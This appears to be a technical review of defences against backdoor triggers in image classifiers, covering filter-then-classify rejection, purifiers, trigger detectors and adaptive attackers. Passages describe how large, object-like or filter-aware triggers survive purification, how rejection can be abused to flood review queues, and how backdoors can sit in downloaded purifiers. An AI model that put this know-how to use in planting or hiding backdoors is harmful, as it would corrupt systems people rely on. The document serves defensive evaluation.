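At ten seconds per picture, a person could review the 913 rejections in the example in about two and a half hours. The reviewer only has to label each picture, so it doesn't matter if the trigger is hard to see, such as faint noise or a slight warp. Staying attentive is harder, because nine out of ten of the pictures are harmless.

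The defender can also compare the suspect model with an independently trained one, which is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. This makes sense when the second model is slower or somewhat less accurate, since the defender would otherwise use it for everything. *SpecGuard* (2026), a detector for language models, makes this comparison for every request. It adapts a technique for faster text generation, in which a small draft model proposes the next few words and a large model accepts or rejects them. The draft model is clean and the large one is suspect. An active backdoor pushes the large model towards the attacker's text, so it accepts fewer of the draft model's proposals. In tests of four backdoors, *SpecGuard* caught 95 percent of triggered requests with a false-positive rate of 3.3 to 9.7 percent. The rate for FtC with AIF on CIFAR-10 is near the top of this range, but the tasks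 are too different for a close comparison.

After rejecting a picture, a service can ask the user for a new photograph, but this also gives an attacker another try. If each triggered picture had an independent 5.93 percent chance of acceptance, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 70 percent chance of at least one success. The service should therefore count rejections per sender. An honest user's first three pictures would all be rejected in about one in 1,800 cases. An attacker blocked after three rejections would still have about a 17 percent chance of getting a picture through first. Both figures are optimistic, because an honest user's pictures may all be hard to classify and an attacker may have several accounts.

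### When a service cannot reject

A car that sees a traffic sign has to act on it, even when the filtered and original labels disagree. Returning the filtered label in those cases is the same as using the filter alone, because the two labels are identical in all other cases. This loses all the accuracy that FtC was meant to preserve. The disagreement can still serve as a warning, for instance to slow down or take another picture.

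TRIM also compares labels, but it repairs the suspicious regions instead of rejecting the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report false-positive rates of 2.9 to 6.2 percent on four kinds of attack. They point out that a changed label does not prove that a region contains a trigger, because removing part of the object can also change the label. FtC has the same limitation.

Object detectors return many objects per picture, so they can also drop only the doubtful ones. *ODPure* (2026) damages a picture in several ways, restores each copy with a diffusion model and keeps the objects that reappear consistently. A single altered copy would be a poor substitute for the original. In one test, damage alone cut mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 78.3 to 42.8 percent, and restoration raised it only to 51.5 percent. After restoration but before the final selection of objects,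 the attack still succeeded 30 percent of the time.

### Using rejection to deny service

FtC also gives an attacker a new way to cause harm. A sticker on a stop sign may no longer make the system classify it as a speed limit sign, but it can make the system discard the picture and give no prediction.

An attacker could also overload a review queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 pictures a day and 10,000 clean ones arrive. FtC sends 827 of the clean pictures to review, which leaves room for 173 more. About 184 triggered pictures could use up that remaining capacity. Someone who knows nothing about the backdoor could do much the same with blurred or ambiguous pictures whose labels change easily.

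Per-sender limits and a separate queue for senders with many rejections both reduce the problem. The defender should also decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. Accepting the original labels would let an attacker flood the queue and then use the trigger. Returning the filtered labels is safer, but they will include the filter's usual mistakes.

### Other detectors that compare predictions

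Several detectors also change the input or the network and check the label again, but they differ in which result they flag. FtC flags a picture if its label changes, whereas SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by increasing factors and flags a picture if its label stays the same. FtC relies on the trigger being more fragile than the object, while SCALE-UP, like STRIP, relies on it being more robust. Both assumptions can hold because a learned filter and increased brightness damage the picture in different ways.

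IBD-PSC follows the same logic as SCALE-UP but amplifies the network's internal activity instead of the pixel values, which cannot exceed 255. Multiplying a pixel of 100 by 3 should give 300, so the limit can distort a trigger. TeCo applies blur, noise and other kinds of damage and checks whether the picture withstands some kinds much better than others. PatchProc alters the picture patch by patch and checks how the label shifts. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) flags object detection results that stay unusually stable when the background changes or vary unusually when the focus changes.

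The table compares error rates in percent. *RPP* (2026) tested ten attacks. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and weigh them against each other. The FtC rates are the CIFAR-10 rates given above.

| Method | Test | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FtC with AIF | CIFAR-10, five attacks | 94 to 99 | 8 to 9 |
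| FtC with VIF | CIFAR-10, five attacks | 89 to 99 | 11 to 12 |
| IBD-PSC | Ten attacks | 69 to 99 | 5 to 25 |
| SCALE-UP | Ten attacks | 45 to 100 | 9 to 32 |
| SCALE-UP | Vision transformers | 85 to 92 | 31 to 65 |
| PatchProc | Vision transformers | 87 to 91 | 18 to 27 |
| TeCo | Vision transformers | 55 to 99 | 40 to 62 |

FtC looks good here, but its designers chose the attacks, and the other tests did not include it. It also needs labelled pictures to train the filter, and these tests used 7,000. IBD-PSC is the strongest of the others, provided the classifier learned from balanced data. *RPP* found that when some classes had far more training pictures than others, IBD-PSC caught only 30 to 56 percent of triggered pictures and flagged 18 to 30 percent of clean ones.

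Attacks whose trigger works only on certain classes are another weak point. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on two such attacks. It measured the chance that a detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50 percent for guessing. SCALE-UP scored between 50 and 60 percent on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and IBD-PSC scored 83 percent in one of four cases and about 50 in the rest. In these attacks, the prediction of the attacker's label depends on the object as well as the trigger, so it may be no more robust than an ordinary prediction. FtC might do better, because it only needs the filter to break the trigger, but Do and colleagues did not test it on such attacks.

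Results for the same detector can also differ greatly between research groups. STRIP missed 96 percent of pictures from the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 tests, but Le and colleagues gave it a score of 99 percent against that attack. A defender should therefore measure a detector on the classifier being protected instead of relying on published rates.

Comparing labels works less well, or not at all, when the output isn't a single label. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted TeCo and STRIP to segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, and neither method could separate clean from triggered pictures. A model that describes a picture in free text has no fixed labels to compare.

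DetectViT, by Huang and colleagues, examines the attention heads of a vision transformer instead of its output. These heads are parallel units that each weigh the image patches differently. A conspicuous trigger makes nearly all the heads focus on the same place, while a faint one makes some heads spread their attention widely and others focus narrowly. DetectViT detected 91 to 100 percent of triggered pictures in four attacks, one of them on an image-captioning model, and flagged 0.2 to 6 percent of clean ones. It took about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per picture, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for TeCo.

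DetectViT sets its thresholds from 64 or 128 clean pictures of any kind, but the choice of pictures matters more than Huang and colleagues suggest. They expect each threshold to flag less than 0.15 percent of clean pictures. For one attack, the actual rate ranged from 4 percent with 128 photographs of flowers to 20 percent with 64 photographs of food. If 1 percent of pictures carried a trigger, about one rejection in five would be an attack at the lower rate, and about one in twenty at the higher rate.

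## Testing a filter and finding the triggers it misses

Because published results for the same method vary so much, a defender should test a filter on the task it will protect. The defender can measure the clean-accuracy drop using only the suspect classifier. Measuring the attack success rate and the recovery drop requires stand-in classifiers with known backdoors, as does tuning VIF.

### A test procedure

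1. Divide the clean pictures into three groups: one to train the filter, one to choose its settings and one for the final measurements.
2. Train stand-ins with the same architecture as the suspect classifier and a different kind of trigger in each: a patch, random noise, a faint photograph, a warp, a trigger made for each picture, and an everyday object.
3. Train single-target and all-target versions of each attack.
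4. Make the triggers larger or stronger in steps, until the filter fails.
5. For every stand-in, prepare the filter exactly as for the suspect classifier, and measure the clean-accuracy drop, the attack success rate and the recovery drop.
6. Repeat the hardest cases with backdoors built by someone who knows the filter.

Do and colleagues divided their clean pictures into only two groups, for training and testing, and apparently chose λ2, the weight of VIF's penalty on information, from results on the test pictures. With one setting to choose and 3,000 pictures, this probably made VIF look only slightly better than it is. A defender who tries many settings on a few hundred pictures could greatly overestimate how well a filter works. Pictures of the same object taken moments apart should go into the same group, because otherwise the filter would be trained on near copies of the test pictures.

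The last group also has to be large. If none of 300 triggered pictures gets the attacker's label, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 pictures. These totals exclude pictures of the target class, for which the attacker's label is correct. An all-target attack has no such pictures, because the attacker's label is always wrong.

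The procedure takes a lot of computing. For CIFAR-10 alone, Do and colleagues trained 15 backdoored classifiers: five with a single target, four with all classes as targets, three with larger patches and three with stronger noise. VIF and AIF have to be trained separately for each classifier, ideally more than once, because AIF's success rates varied by several points between otherwise similar runs. Testing a fixed purifier such as JPEG only requires training the classifiers.

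Research on adversarial examples, where an attacker fools an honestly trained model with small changes to the input, suggests some additions to backdoor tests. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of a model that takes both pictures and text. They compared each purifier with JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise, at settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. A backdoor test should include the same comparison, because a slow filter is pointless if JPEG compression works as well with the same loss of clean accuracy.

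They also found that clean accuracy depends heavily on how the purifier is run. For questions about text in photographs, shrinking each photograph to the diffusion model's input size of 256 by 256 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying it in overlapping tiles at full size lowered accuracy by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs, and by 10.8 points on average with a single run. Runs differ because a diffusion purifier adds random noise and returns a slightly different picture each time. A defender should therefore test at the resolution and with the number of runs that the finished system will use. Variation between runs could also affect VIF, if it keeps drawing random latent values after training.

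### Triggers that cover much of the picture

The standard BadNet+ patch covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, and noise-BI+ normally gives the noise a weight of 0.1. Do and colleagues increased the patch to as much as 23 by 23 pixels and the noise weight to as much as 0.7. The largest patch covers just over half the picture and, wherever it lands, hides a 15-by-15-pixel area in the middle, where the object usually is. A person would notice either trigger, but nobody looks at most of the pictures that an automatic system handles.

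The table gives the results for the two filters and for FtC, which rejects a picture if filtering changes its label. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and lower is better.

| Trigger | Attack success rate: VIF | AIF | Recovery drop: VIF | AIF | Triggers FtC missed: VIF | AIF | Clean pictures FtC rejected: VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5 × 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
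| Patch, 11 × 11 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| Patch, 17 × 17 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Patch, 23 × 23 | 7.2 | 28.1 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 6.8 | 28.0 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| Noise, weight 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| Noise, weight 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 39.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Noise, weight 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 0.7 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
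| Noise, weight 0.7 | 0.2 | 31.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 0.3 | 31.7 | 11.6 | 8.9 |

In the original table for the noise blend, the headings of the two FtC columns are swapped. They are corrected here because the values for the standard weight of 0.1 would otherwise not match the paper's main results.

Against the largest patch, VIF keeps the attack success rate at 7.2 percent. But if this classifier was about as accurate on clean pictures as the others, it labelled only about 17 percent of the triggered pictures correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 9 percent of the pictures would land in the target class by chance, so the 7.2 percent may include no real successes. VIF disabled the trigger, but too little of the picture was left for the classifier to recognise.

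Recovery fails long before the attack success rate rises. With AIF, an attack using an 11 by 11 patch, which covers 12 percent of the picture, succeeds only 3.3 percent of the time, but the recovery drop is already 24 points.

Do and colleagues say poor recovery from large triggers is inevitable for filters like theirs. This is true for the patch, because it replaces the pixels underneath and leaves nothing to restore. But a blend at a weight of 0.7 keeps the original picture at 30 percent of its contrast, so somebody who knew the noise pattern could subtract it and recover most of the picture. VIF and AIF can't do this because neither learns the attacker's pattern. A method that reconstructs the trigger first might do better if the reconstruction is accurate.

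AIF let through 28 percent of the largest patches and 31 percent of the strongest blends, far more than chance would explain. Without the cap on the size of its practice triggers, the rates were 30 and 39 percent, so the cap is probably not the cause. VIF's advantage probably comes from its penalty on information. Random pixels take a lot of information to describe, so keeping a large area of them incurs a large penalty.

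If that is the reason, VIF's low success rates depend on the triggers being random. A large patch or strong blend showing an ordinary scene would take less information to describe, so more of it might pass through the filter. Do and colleagues did not test this. They strengthened BadNet+ and noise-BI+ but not image-BI+, which uses faint photographs. At normal strength, image-BI+ was the attack that VIF and AIF were least effective against on GTSRB and CelebA. A defender with limited computing time should test stronger versions of image-BI+ first.

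FtC with VIF worked well against both kinds of trigger. It missed 6.8 percent of the largest patches and 0.3 percent of the strongest blends, though it also rejected 14 and 12 percent of clean pictures, respectively. With AIF, FtC missed about as many triggers as the filter let through. The older defences Do and colleagues tried were less consistent. STRIP detected large patches but did poorly against strong noise, and NAD left high attack success rates in both cases. Neural Cleanse tended to classify the backdoored models as clean, as it had with large patches in its inventors' own tests.

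### Why all-target attacks survive on MNIST

In an all-target attack, the trigger shifts each picture's label to the next class. Do and colleagues write that their filters perform well against such attacks because the filters aren't sensitive to the number of target classes. In the chart they cite, which covers CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, no all-target attack succeeded on more than 6.7 percent of pictures with VIF or AIF. An appendix gives very different results for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table compares the success rates of all-target attacks on MNIST, in percent, with those of their single-target versions. IF is the plain filter, without compression or practice triggers.

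| Attack | IF: single target | All targets | VIF: single target | All targets | AIF: single target | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ | 2.47 | 75.90 | 2.36 | 49.67 | 3.80 | 19.31 |
| noise-BI+ | 0.16 | 99.30 | 0.04 | 4.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| image-BI+ | 1.29 | 6.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Input-Aware | 0.96 | 95.74 | 1.25 | 63.58 | 1.14 | 23.90 |

These failures differ from those with large triggers. After VIF, the classifier gave 49.2 percent of the BadNet+ pictures the right label, 49.7 percent the attacker's label, and about 1 percent some other label. The digits were still readable, and the label depended on whether enough of the trigger remained. FtC can't catch triggers that survive the filter. With VIF, it missed 50 percent of the BadNet+ pictures and 65 percent of the Input-Aware ones.

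Do and colleagues do not explain why the easiest dataset gave the worst results. Filters of the same design, trained on the same digits, stopped the single-target attacks, so the simple images can't be the whole reason. The main difference between the two cases is the classifier.

A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of backdoor use the trigger differently. In a single-target attack, the trigger and the digit's shape favour different labels. If the picture shows a 3 and the attacker's target is 0, a trigger weakened by the filter no longer outweighs the shape of the 3. In an all-target attack, the classifier presumably learns to recognise the digit and to report the next one when the trigger is present. It has to recognise the 3 to output 4, so the digit's shape doesn't counteract the trigger, and a faint remnant of the trigger may be enough to change the output.

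The background could explain why this happens on MNIST in particular. Clean MNIST pictures are black except for the digit, so a classifier can react to a slight mark in the background without mislabelling clean pictures. CIFAR-10 backgrounds vary so much that, to avoid mislabelling clean pictures, a classifier must react only to marks that match the trigger more closely.

This explanation fits the noise-BI+ results for IF, but not the image-BI+ results. A faint photograph also leaves marks all over the black background, but that attack succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time with VIF. The explanation is therefore a conjecture at best, and bad luck in individual training runs may also have affected the published results.

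As a simple check, the defender could put the filter trained for a single-target classifier in front of the all-target one. If the attack still succeeded, the all-target classifier would have to be reacting to weaker remnants of the trigger. If the attack failed, training the filter through the all-target classifier must have produced a worse filter.

AIF did much better than VIF here, although the triggers it was trained on don't resemble the real ones. Its generator searches for patterns that send every picture to one class, which an all-target trigger doesn't do. Perhaps learning to erase any foreign mark was enough. One in five BadNet+ attacks still worked with AIF. Neither filter lowered clean accuracy on this task by as much as half a percentage point.

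### Triggers that are ordinary content

If the trigger is a real object, such as a pair of glasses on a face, the way VIF and AIF are trained helps the attacker. Removing glasses from clean pictures raises the reconstruction error, so the filters learn to keep glasses.

Better methods of judging a picture by its appearance would not solve this, because an attacker and an honest person can wear the same glasses, and nothing about the glasses marks one photograph as an attack. A filter can remove glasses from everyone or from no one. Removing them from everyone might be acceptable if they don't matter for the task, but the defender would first have to know that glasses were the trigger.

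Do and colleagues mention attacks with physical objects but did not test their filters on any. Their closest test was image-BI+, which uses faint photographs as triggers. These survived the plain filter IF far more often than random noise of the same strength. A solid object should be harder to remove than a faint photograph because it has full contrast and looks natural in the scene.

Lin and colleagues measured a similar effect with adversarial examples. One of their purifiers, SSNI, estimates how disturbed a picture looks and adds more noise when the estimate is higher. When they made smooth but clearly visible changes to product photographs, the estimate rose by only about 1 percent, because the changes looked like normal content. Against their full set of attacks, a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy led to the right decision on 75 percent of pages, compared with 57 percent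 for SSNI.

DC-4, another purifier in the same tests, usually led to the right decision even though a typical smooth change kept 91 percent of its strength after purification. Apparently the changes had to match the model closely, so slight damage was enough to make them fail. A defender can't count on this with a backdoor, because the attacker can train the classifier to recognise glasses in many positions and lighting conditions, so that slight damage makes no difference.

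The defender can still catch such a trigger if the object appears in their labelled pictures. Suppose 30 of 3,000 face pictures show the glasses. A clean classifier that is right 95 percent of the time should get one or two of the 30 wrong, while a backdoored one would give nearly all of them the same label. Overall accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point, so the defender has to sort the errors by predicted class and look for a common object. Training the filter on these pictures could also help, because the classification loss would reward any alteration to the glasses that restored the right label. The most dangerous kind of trigger is therefore an object that looks ordinary to people but rarely appears in the defender's own pictures.

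Methods that test how a region affects the classifier don't depend on whether the object looks suspicious. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's TRIM could in principle find a pair of glasses this way, but it could miss a coat or a painted wall because it skips large regions.

### Attackers who prepare for the filter

Do and colleagues did not test any attack whose designer knew about the filter. They regard the filter's settings as safe because attackers cannot control them, but an attacker may only need to predict them. The paper gives its layouts and settings in full, so a dishonest supplier, who has the classifier and usually more training pictures than the buyer, could train similar filters and measure how well the backdoor survives them. Their argument therefore holds only if a trigger that gets past the supplier's filters tends to fail against the buyer's.

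None of the work described here ran that test on VIF or AIF, but research on adversarial examples offers evidence on the same question. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to defeat one short diffusion purifier, then tried the changes on eight others that they had not used to prepare the attack. Three of these were simple operations (two blurs and JPEG), and five used diffusion models. The changes altered each pixel value by at most 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. On average, they caused a wrong label for 80.4 percent of the pictures, all of which every system had labelled correctly beforehand.

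Keeping the choice of purifier secret was thus weak protection, though two features of the test made the attack easier. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it, as a supplier who built the classifier would. Any wrong label also counted as a success, whereas a backdoor attacker usually wants a particular label.

An attacker can also prepare for a range of settings instead of guessing one. Lin and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression on photographs containing text. Against attacks prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, compression at quality 20 kept the model's accuracy at 66.9 percent. When they added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy dropped to 57.1 percent. At quality 50, which is close to the range the earlier attacks covered, it dropped by less than a percentage point. Quality 20 had therefore seemed more effective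 partly because the earlier attacks weren't prepared for it.

The loss is greater when the attacker knows the exact defence. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model had to choose the requested product from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product to make the model pick it. The table shows how often the model still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages, first when the attacker did not know the purifier and then when the attacker optimised the changes through it. DC-4 is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise in the areas the model attends to than elsewhere. DC-4+ adds more noise elsewhere than DC-4 does.

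| Defence | Clean-accuracy loss (points) | Correct, attacker uninformed (%) | Correct, attacker informed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

When the attacker knew the defence, the model with JPEG was right on only 5 of the 60 pages, worse than picking a product at random. DC-4 and DC-4+ did equally well against the uninformed attacker but differed by 23 points against the informed one.

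DC-4+ is the best evidence so far that purifiers can work against attackers who prepare for them. Its extra noise makes its clean accuracy 2.3 points lower than DC-4's. But Lin and colleagues treat the results for diffusion purifiers against informed attackers as upper limits, because it is difficult to compute a good attack through a denoiser that uses fresh noise every time. With 60 pages, the margin of error for DC-4+ is also about 10 points either way.

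In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked image compressors on ImageNet with full knowledge of the defence. With JPEG compression, a standard classifier was right on only 5.2 percent of pictures when pixels could change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and on 0.2 percent when they could change by up to 8. Compressors based on neural networks did better if their output looked like a real photograph. With one of them, CRDR, which has an adjustable level of realism, accuracy was 16.3 percent at low realism and 34.5 percent at high realism.

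Räber and colleagues attribute the improvement to invented but believable detail, which hides the attacker's changes and keeps the picture close to what the classifier saw in training. They found no sign that the improvement came merely from making the attack harder to compute. But with larger changes, of 16 steps, accuracy with CRDR was below 8 percent at either level of realism. These results are not encouraging for VIF, because the compressors in the study are also variational autoencoders, and VIF's somewhat blurred output is more like that of their less realistic versions. But VIF also learns from the classifier's errors, which these compressors do not, so a direct test could turn out differently.

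These results do not carry over to backdoors without adjustment. Someone making adversarial examples can wait until the filter is finished and then fit the changes to each picture. A backdoor attacker has to deliver the classifier before the buyer trains VIF or AIF through it, which favours the defender. But only the backdoor attacker can decide during training what the classifier responds to, including whatever remains of a trigger after filtering. Triggers that survive JPEG already exist. REFINE tests an informed attacker, but not one who trained triggers to survive the filter.

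A fair test of VIF or AIF would give the evaluator the filter's code, architecture and usual settings before they build the backdoor. The defender would then train a new filter on the finished classifier, using a new random initialization and clean images the evaluator hasn't seen. If the evaluator's attack succeeds much more often than the standard attacks in steps 2 to 4, the published rates understate the risk from an attacker who has read about the filter.

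Researchers who report such a test should say exactly what the attacker knew, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not the defence. Räber and colleagues use it for one who knows about the defence and can run it, but can't compute gradients through it.

A low success rate may also mean that the evaluator's attack was poor. Lin and colleagues recommend two checks for purifiers of adversarial examples that also make sense for backdoors. The first is to run the attack's search several times longer and see whether the results still change. The second is to allow a larger change to the picture, which gives the attacker strictly more options. If the attack then succeeds less often, the search is at fault and the low rate is weak evidence that the filter works.

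A supplier who still has the classifier's weights can also attack it without a backdoor, using ordinary adversarial examples, and the results above then apply directly. Do and colleagues designed VIF and AIF to remove triggers and report no tests against adversarial examples, so a buyer who distrusts the supplier should include adversarial examples in the test. A purifier that the defender downloads can also contain a backdoor. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this for diffusion models in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*.
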